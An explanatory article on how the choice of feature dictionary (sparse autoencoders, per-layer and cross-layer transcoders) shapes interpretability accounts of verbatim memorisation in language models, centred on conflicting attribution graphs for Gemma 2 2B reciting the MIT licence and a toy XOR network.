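# How the choice of feature dictionary affects interpretability conclusions about memorisation in language models

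## Verbatim recall, feature dictionaries and the circuits built from them

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network when it produces an output. Researchers in this field try to explain, among other things, verbatim recall, in which a language model is given the beginning of a passage from its training data and reproduces the rest word for word. Recall matters for privacy and copyright. It also suits the field's methods, because anyone who has the training text can check the output against it.

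Explanations of a model's behaviour start from its activations, the thousands of numbers it computes for every word. Few of these numbers mean anything on their own, so researchers first translate them using a feature dictionary, a learned set of directions of which only a few are active at a time. Researchers must choose the dictionary's design, its size and the text it is trained on, and two reasonable choices can lead to different explanations of how the model recites the same passage.

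### Reciting, guessing and knowing

The usual test for verbatim recall takes a passage from the training data, gives the model the first part (the prefix) and compares the model's continuation with the rest (the suffix). Lengths are in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes one at a time. Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, count a passage as memorised if the model, prompted with its first 32 tokens, generates the next 32 exactly. Most such tests use greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs its most probable next token, so that the same prompt gives the same answer every time. *A Lightweight Method to Disrupt Memorized Sequences in LLM* (2025) writes the condition as a formula. For every position i in the suffix,

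xᵢ = argmax p(x′ | prefix, x₀ … xᵢ₋₁)

To pass the test, the model must rank the true token first at every step, so one changed token anywhere in the suffix makes it fail.

Passing a verbatim recall test is evidence about the model's weights. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) distinguishes extraction, which is getting training text out in the model's output, from memorisation, which covers reconstructing that text by any examination of the model. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, describe how Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, given a short snippet from the opening of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, generated a near-exact copy of the whole 304-page book. The same procedure applied to Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, which was also in the training data, produced plausible prose but no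 near-verbatim text. They stress that how the weights hold the Harry Potter book is an open scientific question, even for the people who build the models.

A model can also match a passage it has not memorised. Prashanth and colleagues give the example of the string "23: 0xf1, 24: 0xf2, 25: 0xf3". A model that continues the count correctly reproduces the training text, and it could do so even if the text had never been in the training data. With ordinary prose, how often this happens depends heavily on the length of the text being matched. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, tested OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training data is public, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before its training cutoff and 5,000 matched passages from entries dated after it. With 10-token suffixes, the model reproduced 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of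 the later passages, which it could not have memorised. With 50-token suffixes, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the 0.04% came from one passage that turned out to have been in the training data.

If a researcher classifies passages as "recited" because a short stretch matches the training data, some of them are ordinary predictions. Finding that ordinary grammar circuits produced those passages doesn't show how the model recalls memorised text.

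Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025), in *Guess or Recall?*, looked for the same distinction inside the model. They took passages that Pythia models (open models, here with 2.8 to 12 billion parameters) reproduce exactly, and trained small image-recognition networks to sort the models' attention weights into categories. The division that worked best separated passages that were not memorised, passages guessed because the prefix constrains about half the suffix or more, and passages recalled. Its worst-classified category scored 89.0 out of 100 on the F1 measure of accuracy, against 64.7 for the worst category in the four-way division that Prashanth and colleagues had proposed. Three categories are easier to separate than four, but the three-way division still scored higher than the best four-way one after a correction for chance. They conclude that a significant share of the passages that pass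 the 32-token test are guesses. Their evidence comes only from attention and does not cover the rest of the network.

Verbatim recall also differs from factual knowledge. A model that has learned the capital of France can give it in response to many wordings, and the answer is only a token or two. Verbatim recall requires one exact wording, down to the commas and words like "of the". Research on factual knowledge has often looked for a single place in the network that holds the fact. Drawing on earlier work by Huang, Yang and Potts, Dentan and colleagues write that no single encoding at one point accounts for the recall of a full paragraph. In their account, certain token sequences in the prefix trigger influential tokens of the suffix, and the model's general language ability fills in the text between them. If this is right, recall mixes memory and grammar regardless of which feature dictionary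 is used to study it.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

A transformer, the design behind today's language models, turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention sublayer, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each token separately. Both add their output to a running total called the residual stream. The stream at any layer is therefore the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all earlier sublayers, and the methods below rely on separating it into these parts.

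Neurons, the individual numbers inside an MLP, are hard to use as units of explanation because many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. A common hypothesis is that this results from superposition, which the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) briefly defines as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. The survey's smallest example stores two on/off features in a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. If only the first feature is on, h is 1, and if only the second is on, h is −1, so the sign shows which one is on. The scheme fails only when both are on, because h is then 0, the same as when neither is on. If each feature is on independently 1% of the time, this happens on about one in 10,000 inputs, so sparse features can share a dimension with few errors.

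Three features can fit into a plane in the same way, as arrows 120 degrees apart. When one is active with strength 1, a readout along either of the others gives −½, and setting negative values to zero removes this interference. Neither axis of the plane stands for a feature, so an analyst who looked at the two coordinates separately would see mixtures of features. Superposition is still a hypothesis about any particular trained model because, as Shi and colleagues point out, rotating a set of non-overlapping features also makes every neuron respond to several of them.

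### Three kinds of dictionary

A feature dictionary tries to recover the arrows. It consists of an encoder matrix E, with one row per feature, and a decoder matrix D, with one column per feature. In a general form that Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, give for the whole family:

z = f(Ex + b)

ŷ = Dz + c

Here x is the vector the dictionary reads, z lists how active each feature is, ŷ is the dictionary's prediction, and b and c are learned constants. A feature's encoder row determines when it fires, and its decoder column is the direction it writes to. From here on, "feature" means a unit of such a dictionary, which may or may not correspond to anything the network uses.

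The function f keeps activations from going negative and helps make most of them zero. It can be ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, or TopK, which keeps the k largest values and zeroes the others. It can also be JumpReLU, which leaves a value unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and zeroes it otherwise. Dictionary size is the number of features, which according to Hanna and colleagues is often at least 32 times the length of x. L0 is the average number of features active on a token.

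A sparse autoencoder (SAE) reads the activations at one place in the model and predicts those same activations. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained theirs to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where x̂ is the reconstruction. The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand one adds up the feature activations, and so charges the dictionary for every feature it uses. The constant λ sets the exchange rate between them, and the person who trains the dictionary picks it. Nothing in the loss mentions meaning, or the steps by which the model computes. The hope is that sparse reconstructions turn out to be readable, and they often do.

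A per-layer transcoder (PLT) has the same parts and a different target. It reads the input of one layer's MLP and predicts that MLP's output, so the loss becomes

‖MLP(x) − ŷ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

A transcoder imitates a step of the network's computation, whereas an SAE describes what is present at one point in the network. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) chose transcoders because the connection between an SAE feature before an MLP and one after it runs through the MLP's nonlinear neurons, so its strength changes with the input. Two transcoder features are connected by a fixed weight, the dot product of the earlier feature's decoder vector with the later feature's encoder vector. Dunefsky and Chlenski also blindly rated 50 random features of each kind from the 410-million-parameter Pythia model. They found 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE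 features interpretable, so using transcoders did not visibly reduce interpretability. They rated the features on general web text, so the comparison does not test interpretability on recited passages in particular.

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) also reads each layer's MLP input, but a feature that reads at one layer may write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, the Anthropic paper behind much of the present method, reconstruct the MLP output at layer ℓ as

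ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) z(1) + D(2→ℓ) z(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) z(ℓ)

with a separate decoder for every pair of layers. They train all layers together, on the sum of the squared errors over layers plus a sparsity penalty, λ Σ tanh(c · ‖dᵢ‖ · aᵢ), where aᵢ is a feature's activation, dᵢ all its decoder vectors strung together, and c another constant to choose. The tanh flattens out, so that a feature which is already strongly active costs little more if it grows.

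CLTs are more complex than PLTs, but they can represent a feature once when similar versions of it recur across layers, whereas a set of PLTs represents it again in each layer. CLTs can also be very large. Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs of up to 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) needed 17 hours on eight high-end GPUs to train one for the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, with 65,536 features in each of 16 layers. The circuit-tracer library of Hanna and colleagues does no training and instead loads transcoders that others have published. An analyst who works this way inherits someone else's choice of architecture, size, sparsity and training text, often without a second dictionary to compare.

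### From a dictionary to an attribution graph

Replacing every MLP in a model with its transcoder reconstruction produces a replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues found that their largest CLT for an 18-layer test model gave the same most likely next token as the original on half of a varied set of prompts. To exclude uninteresting cases, they used only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. That filter probably removes most recited text, since a model in the middle of a memorised passage typically gives the next token a very high probability. The 50% figure is therefore a poor guide to how well a replacement model recites, and could be too high or too low.

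To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues adjust the replacement model so that its outputs on that prompt exactly match the original model's. They fix the attention patterns (how much each token draws on each earlier one) and the normalisation factors (which rescale the residual stream before each sublayer) at their values from the original model's run. At every layer and token, they also add back whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct, as an error node. On this prompt, the only nonlinear step left is each feature's own activation function, so the input to any feature is a sum of contributions from earlier nodes.

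Those contributions are the edges of the attribution graph. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the candidate output tokens. The edge from feature s to feature t is

A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activation of s. For two PLT features on the same token, w is essentially the dot product of decoder and encoder described above. If the path runs through an attention head, w also includes the frozen attention weight and the head's linear map, and for a CLT feature it sums over all the layers the feature writes to before t reads. Full graphs can have millions of edges, so a pruning step keeps the most influential part; with default settings Ameisen and colleagues cut the number of nodes tenfold and lose about 20% of the behaviour explained.

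Because attention patterns are frozen, an attribution graph shows what information a head moved but not why the head attended to that position. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so the graph cannot trace influences back past them. Each graph also explains only one next-token prediction, so a 32-token recitation requires 32 graphs.

### A small graph with invented numbers

Suppose a model completes "Four score and seven" with "years". All numbers are invented, the constants b and c are zero, and any edge not listed is zero. Three features in the dictionary are active. An "address" feature, which responds to the opening of Lincoln's speech, fires at "score" with activation 4.0. A "number" feature fires at "seven" with activation 2.0. A "say years" feature in a later layer also fires at "seven" and promotes the word "years".

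| From | To | Activation × weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| address feature | say-years feature | 4.0 × 0.5 | 2.0 |
| number feature | say-years feature | 2.0 × 0.5 | 1.0 |
| token "seven" | say-years feature | – | 0.6 |
| error node, earlier layer | say-years feature | – | 0.4 |
| say-years feature | output "years" | 4.0 × 1.5 | 6.0 |
| address feature | output "years" | 4.0 × 0.25 | 1.0 |
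| number feature | output "years" | 2.0 × 0.25 | 0.5 |
| error node, later layer | output "years" | – | 1.5 |

The contributions to the say-years feature add up to 4.0. This is above its threshold, which we can set at 1.0, so its activation is 4.0. The score (logit) of "years" is 9.0, of which 6.0 comes from the say-years feature. Tracing back through that feature, the address feature accounts for 4.0 of the 9.0, with 1.0 coming directly and 3.0 through the say-years feature. The number feature accounts for 2.0, the token "seven" for 0.9 and the error nodes for 2.1. One would describe this as a general number circuit with an added contribution from something specific to the speech.

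Another dictionary for the same model could have a single feature that fires only on this sentence. With activation 3.0 and weight 2.0, this feature contributes 6.0 directly to "years", and the token and error nodes supply the remaining 3.0. This graph looks like a lookup table. Both graphs must add up to 9.0 because the error nodes make up any shortfall, so we can't choose between them by checking whether they match the model's output.

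An intervention might settle the question. Ablation sets a feature's activation to zero and measures what changes. For example, Cunningham and colleagues ablated an SAE feature that fires on apostrophes and found that the prediction it lowered most was the "s" that usually comes next. Steering sets the activation to a chosen higher or lower value and lets the model continue.

In the first invented graph, ablating the address feature halves the say-years feature and lowers "years" from 9.0 to 5.0. If the runner-up, "days", is at 5.5 and does not depend on the address feature, the model outputs "days" and the recitation breaks. Ablating the number feature leaves "years" at 7.0, and the recitation survives as long as "days" does not rise. Steering the address feature up to 8.0 would raise "years" to 13.0. Thresholds also matter, because if the say-years feature needed an input of 2.5 to fire,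 ablating the address feature would turn it off completely and leave "years" at 2.0.

These are the graph's predictions, and the real model may respond differently because its attention patterns can shift and its MLPs are not transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues call the match between the two responses mechanistic faithfulness, the degree to which the dictionary's circuit follows the model's steps and not just its outputs. In their tests, which were not specific to memorisation, the effects of perturbations generally agreed qualitatively with the graphs, with some deviations. Shi and colleagues rank claims about features by the evidence they need. Faithfulness ranks highest, above showing that a reconstruction preserves the model's behaviour or that an intervention changes it, and requires the account to predict the results of changes it was not fitted to.

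### Four conclusions that may depend on the dictionary

Researchers use feature dictionaries and the circuits built from them to locate recall in the network, but the result depends partly on the dictionary's architecture. An SAE can only find what is present where it reads. A PLT assigns each step to the layer whose MLP it imitates, whereas a CLT feature appears in the graph at the layer where it reads, even if most of its effect arrives ten layers later. The same step could look early in one graph and late in another. Studies that don't use dictionaries also disagree about location. Some tie memorisation to the lower layers, while another reduced it by switching off attention in the highest layers. Dentan and colleagues attribute the conflict to samples that mix guessed passages, which show up in lower layers, with recalled ones, which show up in short-range attention in upper layers.

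Another conclusion concerns mechanism, meaning whether the model looks the passage up or reuses general circuits. The two invented Lincoln graphs differ on this, although both add up to 9.0. Of the four conclusions, this one depends most on the dictionary, because "lookup" in practice means that the graph contains a feature specific to the passage. Whether such a feature exists depends on the dictionary's capacity and on what its training objective rewarded.

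A study may also name the features responsible for the recall. An index such as "feature 3829 in layer 8" identifies a feature only within one trained dictionary. A claim about that feature is of wider interest only if a separately trained dictionary has a feature that fires on the same text and writes in much the same direction.

Finally, a study may report that removing certain features stops the recitation. This result still depends on the dictionary, which supplies the direction to remove, although it seems the safest of the four because it is measured on the original model's output. The strict test for recall also makes recitation easy to stop. One different token out of 32 is enough, whether the intervention removed the memory or only disrupted the sentence.

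## Two transcoders, two explanations of a recited software licence

The MIT licence is a short notice that programmers attach to free software, and the web holds a huge number of copies. It gives recipients the right to "use, copy, modify, merge, publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell copies of the Software". Given the licence up to "and/or", Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, predicts " sell" with nearly 100% probability. In *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, Lange and colleagues (2026) traced this prediction once with per-layer transcoders and once with a cross-layer transcoder, and the two graphs suggest different mechanisms.

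In the PLT graph, two groups of late-layer features act together at the token " or". One group promotes all words related to selling, whatever their form, including " sold", " selling" and " sale". The other fires on lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more of them, such as " edit", " build" and " bake". Their combined effect favours " sell", which fits both groups. The verb features get input from the verbs already in the list and from features for software and legal text. The selling features get input from features that recognise the "and/or" construction and from others that recognise software licences. Some tokens of the licence also connect directly to the selling features, and Lange and colleagues suggest that these links may be the memorised part. On their reading, the general circuits are always running, and a few lookup features adjust those circuits' predictions to match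 the actual wording of the licence.

The CLT graph also contains a feature that promotes words about selling and another that fires on exactly the commas in this list of verbs. But both get most of their input directly from features in layers 0 and 1, which either identify single tokens or fire on almost any text. The graph has no step for verb lists or licences. It looks like a lookup table in which these particular tokens lead to " sell".

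How someone would try to make the model forget the licence depends on which graph they have. If the PLT graph is right, most of the features behind " sell" also serve ordinary functions in other texts, and removing them would probably damage the model's grammar. If the CLT graph is right, the memory is largely separate from the grammar, and removing it might leave the grammar intact.

### The verb features outside the licence

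Lange and colleagues tested whether the verb features in the PLT graph are general. They had a language model write 20 prompts with lists of present-tense verbs and 20 control prompts. The features fired at the expected position in 11 of the 20 verb-list prompts and in none of the controls. Steering two of the features, one in layer 22 and one in layer 25, with a strength of −0.7 made Gemma continue the real licence with " selling" instead of " sell". They then wrote a fictional licence with a similar list of verbs. The same features fired there, and steering shifted the predictions towards " publishing", " printing" and " licensing".

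The firing test is the more informative of these results. A feature that fires on freshly written lists of verbs can't be specific to the MIT licence, so the model also uses at least one ingredient of the recitation elsewhere. The label "lists of present-tense verbs" is still too broad, because the features didn't fire on nine of the 20 lists. There were also only 20 control texts, so a feature that fires on one such text in ten would still have a 12% chance of not firing on any of them.

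The change from " sell" to " selling" under steering confirms what the feature's direction does to the output, but not how the model arrives at that output. Layer 25 is the last layer of this model, so a feature there writes almost directly to the output, and subtracting a direction that raises present-tense verbs will lower them nearly by construction. Ameisen and colleagues make the general point that steering experiments all but guarantee a feature's direct effects, and that only its indirect effects on later features test the graph.

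Lange and colleagues found no counterpart to the verb features in the CLT's graph of the licence. They argue that a CLT could reasonably merge the verb step with an earlier licence feature if that step occurred only in the licence. Since it also occurs in other texts, leaving it out removes a real intermediate step. One reader objected that this shows only that one CLT missed one feature in one case, which can happen for ordinary reasons, such as the dictionary being too small. Lange and colleagues replied that the way CLTs are trained makes them miss intermediate features systematically. One passage can't support that claim, so they also built a toy model and analysed the training penalty.

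### What cross-layer transcoders were built to gain

*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) explains why a dictionary might span several layers. Superposition spreads a feature over many neurons, which can be in different layers. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so two neighbouring layers receive nearly the same input and can work almost like parallel branches. If a model has more layers than a computation has steps, it can therefore split one step across several layers. In this case, called cross-layer superposition, a dictionary that covers only one layer captures only part of the feature.

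Features also persist once the model has computed them. In a hypothetical example from the same paper, two features combine into a third over a few layers, and all three stay in the residual stream. Separate SAEs at each layer would need 13 features to describe this, but an ideal crosscoder (the paper's name for a dictionary spanning several layers) would need three.

Ameisen and colleagues describe a related source of clutter. In many models the residual stream grows rapidly in magnitude from layer to layer, so information from early layers becomes relatively weaker unless later layers keep amplifying it. PLTs represent each round of amplification as a new feature. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", their PLT graph contains a path of length seven consisting only of Copenhagen features, which the CLT collapses into features in layer 1. The shorter path makes the graph easier to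 read and less fragile, since a single missing feature in a long chain stops an analyst from tracing it further back.

Ameisen and colleagues illustrate the gain with pairs of graphs from dictionaries of 10 million features each. On a prompt about capital cities, the average path from the prompt to the output took 2.3 steps in the CLT graph and 3.7 in the PLT graph. On a different prompt, the CLT graph had the higher replacement score, 0.61 against 0.37. This score is the share of influence that travels from the prompt's tokens to the output entirely through features, without passing through an error node. The completeness score, which measures how much of each node's input comes from something other than errors, was almost the same for that prompt's two graphs, at 0.80 and 0.78. Across the full set of test prompts, switching from PLTs to CLTs improved the scores more than any other change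 of method.

Shorter paths alone can raise the replacement score, because each step can lose some influence to error nodes. If each step kept 80% of the influence, a two-step path would keep 64% and a four-step path 41%. A dictionary that shortened its paths by skipping real steps could therefore also score higher.

Ameisen and colleagues saw this risk in the Copenhagen example. In the PLT graph, the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two groups reinforce each other over several layers. The CLT graph shows none of this. Ameisen and colleagues write that if the underlying model works this way, the CLT is unfaithful. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues had already warned in 2024 that a cross-layer description would probably differ from the model's own causal structure.

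Lange and colleagues consider a collapse legitimate in cross-layer superposition, where several layers add to the same feature and no layer needs the result of the one before. They consider it illegitimate in a multi-step circuit, where one layer computes an intermediate feature and a later layer reads it and turns it into something else. If the earlier layer's output lies in a direction largely orthogonal to the later layer's output, the earlier layer isn't just amplifying, and the circuit has two steps.

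### A network whose steps are known

For language models nobody has the true circuit to compare with. Lange and colleagues therefore built a tiny network by hand, with two MLP layers and no attention, which computes

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

The inputs are +1 for true and −1 for false. XOR is true when its two inputs differ, and AND is true when both of its parts are. Layer 0 has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

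g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

Neuron e is 1 when a is true and b is false, and 0 otherwise. Neuron f covers the opposite case, so e + f is 1 exactly when a and b differ. Neurons g and h do the same for c and d. Layer 1 has a single neuron that combines them:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

| a, b, c, d | e | f | g | h | i |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1, −1, −1, +1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
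| +1, −1, +1, +1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| +1, +1, −1, −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network thus computes the XORs first and then the AND. Each of the nine quantities has its own direction in the residual stream, so a researcher can tell which one a dictionary feature uses.

Lange and colleagues trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. It reconstructed both layers perfectly, but it replaced the two-step calculation with a lookup table. Only eight features ever fired, all in layer 0. Four of them correspond to the four inputs for which the whole expression is true, and each writes the intermediate values and the final answer together. The other four each detect that one of the XORs is false and cancel what the first four would otherwise write. One feature is active on a true input, and two or three are active on a false input.

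A PLT trained on the same network also reconstructed everything perfectly, but with the right steps. Its layer-1 feature reads only e, f, g and h, and fires only when the answer is true. The PLT did not learn a lookup table, although it could have, since inputs a to d are still present in the residual stream at that point.

An intervention can distinguish the two dictionaries, even though both reproduce the outputs perfectly on all 16 inputs. According to the CLT, layer 0 writes the final answer directly, so cutting the connection from layer 0 to layer 1 should leave the answer intact. In the real network, cutting it destroys the answer.

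The toy model proves that a CLT can match a network exactly and still be wrong about its steps. It is weaker evidence that the sparsity penalty causes this error. A dictionary that copied the network's five neurons would average 1.25 active features per input, because each neuron fires on a quarter of the inputs. The trained CLT averaged about two, so training settled on the lookup table even though the faithful solution was available and sparser. The case that the penalty pushes CLTs towards lookup tables depends on a separate argument about how heavily each solution is penalised.

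### Why a shortcut costs so little

The usual CLT penalty grows with the length of a feature's concatenated decoder vectors, which is the square root of the sum of their squared lengths. Suppose a feature has an activation of 1 and each of its decoder vectors has length 1. The table compares this penalty with one that adds up the lengths layer by layer, leaving out the tanh for now.

| Arrangement | Strung together | Added up |
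|---|---|---|
| One feature, one decoder | 1 | 1 |
| One feature, two decoders | 1.41 | 2 |
| One feature, nine decoders | 3 | 9 |
| Nine features, one decoder each | 9 | 9 |

A feature that writes to nine layers incurs a penalty of 3, while nine features that write to one layer each incur a total penalty of 9. The lower penalty makes sense if the nine layers really share one feature, because there is then a reason for the CLT to represent it once. But the same reduction applies when the later layers compute something new. To represent the second step of a circuit faithfully, the CLT has to activate another feature, which adds 1 to the penalty. Giving an already active feature a second decoder that imitates the result adds 0.41, and a ninth decoder adds only 0.17.

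Ameisen and colleagues use a tanh that caps each feature's penalty at λ. For strongly active features, this further lowers the penalty for one feature with several decoders relative to several separate features. If a feature is active enough that its penalty with one decoder is λ tanh(2) = 0.96λ, its penalty with nine decoders is λ tanh(6), which rounds to 1.00λ. Nine separate features would have a total penalty of 8.7λ. CLTs that use TopK instead of a penalty do not penalise additional decoders.

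One objection is that shallow networks usually need far more units than deep ones to compute the same thing, so a CLT that skips steps should need more features. Lange and colleagues accept this in principle. They expect CLTs to skip steps wherever the lookup is small enough, so they predict that a good part of a model's computation, but not all of it, will move into early features.

### Early layers in GPT-2, Gemma and Qwen

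The first prediction is about which layers contain a CLT's active features. Lange and colleagues trained a CLT and a set of PLTs on GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model. Both used the same 100 million tokens of web text, 10,000 features per layer and roughly 12 to 15 active features per layer. They trained the PLTs jointly, as one does with a CLT, so the two runs differed in little besides the decoders. The PLTs had a similar number of active features in each layer, but the CLT often had more than three times as many in layer 0 as in later layers, and very few in the last layers.

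This L0 profile would appear if early features took over later steps, but also if many features really were present from layer 0 onwards, since a CLT should represent those once, at the start. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that a feature which persists from layer 0 to layer 10 can look identical to a shortcut past layers 1 to 9. The profile therefore shows that computation has moved towards the early layers of the graph, but not how much of the move is legitimate.

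A second comparison measured influence on the output in Gemma 2 2B. For each prompt, the researchers added up the positive contributions to the top prediction from features in layers 0 to n and divided by the total from all layers:

C(n) = (contributions from layers 0 … n) / (contributions from all layers)

With the PLTs, C(n) rose roughly in a straight line, so every layer contributed a similar share. With the CLT, it jumped at layer 1, and nearly all of the contribution came from layers 0 and 1. A third of the prompts were memorised texts such as the MIT licence, a third were hand-made and a third were ordinary sentences from the web. The number of prompts is 60 in the study's text but 45 in the figure caption. The study describes the result for all the prompts together, so we can't tell whether the CLT relies more on early layers for memorised text than for other text.

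Part of the jump comes from how effects are recorded, because a CLT graph records a feature's whole effect at the layer where the feature reads its input. The comparison is also less controlled than the one on GPT-2. The CLT came from Hanna and Piotrowski and the PLTs from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope collection, so they may differ in size, sparsity and training text as well as in architecture.

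The concentration of active features in GPT-2's first layer does not carry over to Qwen3-8B-Base, a larger open model from Alibaba with 36 layers. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, trained CLTs on this model. Their method ranks the features of all layers in a single list for each token and keeps the top 360, an average of ten per layer, which the CLT can distribute freely across layers. Most went to the middle layers, with a peak of 14.4 in layer 16. A CLT trained with the more usual JumpReLU function also peaked in layer 16, but its distribution was much more uneven, ranging from 1.4 to 28.5 active features per layer.

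The middle layers of Qwen are also the hardest to reconstruct. When Zhuo and colleagues gave every layer exactly ten features, the CLT left over 40% of the variance unexplained in layers 15 to 19, but only 5 to 12% in the first few layers. From layer 5 to layer 27, the number of features a layer received under the free allocation had a correlation of 0.85 with this difficulty. The first layers are an exception. Layer 3 received 13.8 features, far more than its difficulty would suggest, which Zhuo and colleagues attribute to the effect that Lange and colleagues describe. The last layer kept only 0.9 active features per token. Several of the layers just before it are moderately hard to reconstruct but also received few features, because features from earlier layers write to them.

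This is relevant to the licence, although Qwen is a different model and Zhuo and colleagues studied general text. The PLT's verb features are in layers 22 and 25 of Gemma's 26. If CLTs for Gemma also have few features in the last layers, a feature that adjusts a verb's form just before the output is unlikely to appear in the layer where the model computes it.

Cross-Layer TopK improves CLTs by the usual measures. Unexplained variance fell to 27.1%, from 32.2% for the JumpReLU version, with 20% fewer active features. The replacement score rose to 0.617, compared with 0.577 when every layer had the same budget. But the method doesn't address skipped steps and may make them more common. It ranks each feature by its activation times the length of its decoder vectors joined across layers, so at equal activation a feature that writes to many layers outranks one that writes to a single layer. The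 gain in replacement score also may not apply to recited text. Like Ameisen and colleagues, Zhuo and colleagues left out tokens that the model predicted with high confidence (here, a probability above about 82%), which rules out a token like " sell" in the licence.

### Which graph is right?

Lange and colleagues say they can't be sure which explanation is right. Gemma may really recite the licence by a shallow lookup, in which case the CLT is right and the PLTs show intermediate steps that Gemma doesn't take. PLTs are not a neutral reference, since they can learn datapoint features, which fire on one repeated input and produce its answer. They call their language-model results "preliminary evidence" in the abstract, and the project was a one-week research sprint.

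More general tests of faithfulness do not favour PLTs. Ameisen and colleagues perturbed features in their 18-layer model and compared the responses of the replacement model and the original. The direction of the response matched about equally well for both kinds of dictionary. The PLTs were more accurate one layer after the perturbation, but errors then grew slightly faster in the largest PLTs than in the CLTs. If CLTs skipped steps constantly and PLTs never did, the gap would probably be clearer. However, these tests covered ordinary text, and skipping could be more common in recitation.

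A CLT can probably skip steps most easily on memorised text. The toy model is limited to 16 inputs. A lookup table for a realistic range of inputs would be enormous, and Lange and colleagues note that this could force a CLT to represent the real steps. A memorised passage is an exception because it amounts to a single input and needs only one entry. But the language model itself is also more likely to store a passage that it saw thousands of times than to work it out. We would expect a lookup-like CLT graph in either case, so the graph alone is weak evidence of what the model does.

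Lookup-like graphs also appear for tasks that don't involve reciting. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a joint review by researchers from five organisations, gives addition as an example. Other work had found that models represent numbers along a helix and add them by trigonometry, but attribution graphs of the same task show separate lookup features for different combinations of inputs. In another example from the review, the company Goodfire applied a CLT for GPT-2 to the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Some of its features fired only when the year ended in a number close to 11, and the review attributes this narrowness to the way sparse transcoders are trained. A CLT graph that looks like a lookup table is therefore weak evidence of memorisation unless the same dictionary produces a different kind of graph on comparable text that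 the model has not memorised.

Both licence graphs may also be partly right. In the same review, graphs for Gemma 2 2B on "The state containing Dallas has its capital in" show "Texas" features leading to "say Austin" features, alongside direct paths from Dallas to Austin. This is recall of a fact rather than a passage, but it suggests that the model can use both an intermediate step and a shortcut for the same prediction. The PLT graph for " sell" also contains both general circuits and direct links from the licence's tokens. The disagreement would then be about how much each route contributes, which is hard to judge from a drawing of the graph.

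One reader raised a different objection, that an unfaithful circuit only matters if it makes wrong predictions about new inputs, and suggested feeding the toy network values other than +1 and −1. With a = 1, b = −0.5, c = 1 and d = −1, for example, the true network gives e = 0.5, g = 1 and i = 0.5, but the CLT's training doesn't determine what its lookup table would return. Lange and colleagues agreed that the test would be useful, and linked it to their unexplained observation that CLTs fail on memorised sequences. But they hold that faithfulness requires more than correct predictions. Two systems could multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school, and a circuit that described one would still be wrong about the other.

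For memorisation, the practical difference between these positions is small. Whether the model looks up " sell" or assembles it matters because it affects what happens when someone edits the prompt or removes a feature. In the licence, the two graphs suggest different results for a list that reads "publishing, distributing, sublicensing, and/or". The PLT graph implies that the verb features should turn off while the selling features stay on, making " selling" more likely relative to " sell". The CLT graph has no separate part for verb form and gives no reason to expect this change. The invented licence comes close to such a test, but the researchers used it to check the PLT's features, not to compare the two graphs' predictions.

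### Attempts to remove the discount

Lange and colleagues propose several changes to CLT training, none of which they had systematically tested. They consider the most promising to be summing the decoder lengths across layers, so that nine decoders of length 1 incur a penalty of 9 rather than 3. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues had already used the summed version in their crosscoders, partly because it made the loss comparable with that of separate SAEs. They also noted that penalising the length of the concatenated decoders instead gives a better trade-off between reconstruction error and the total number of active features, so a CLT with summed lengths may look worse on the standard measures even if it is more faithful.

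In reply to the study, someone who had already tried the summed version on CLTs for Qwen 3 reported that it barely changed how L0 was spread over the layers, but widened the range of decoder lengths, which made the constant inside the tanh harder to set. The report is informal and concerns L0, not faithfulness. The tanh may explain why the change had little effect on L0. For the strongly active feature in the earlier example, the penalty on nine decoders is tanh(6) when they are concatenated and tanh(18) when their lengths are summed, and both round to 1.00. The total penalty on nine separate features is still 8.7. Summing the lengths inside the tanh therefore barely changes the discount for strongly active features. Removing the discount would require applying the tanh to each layer's decoder separately and adding the results.

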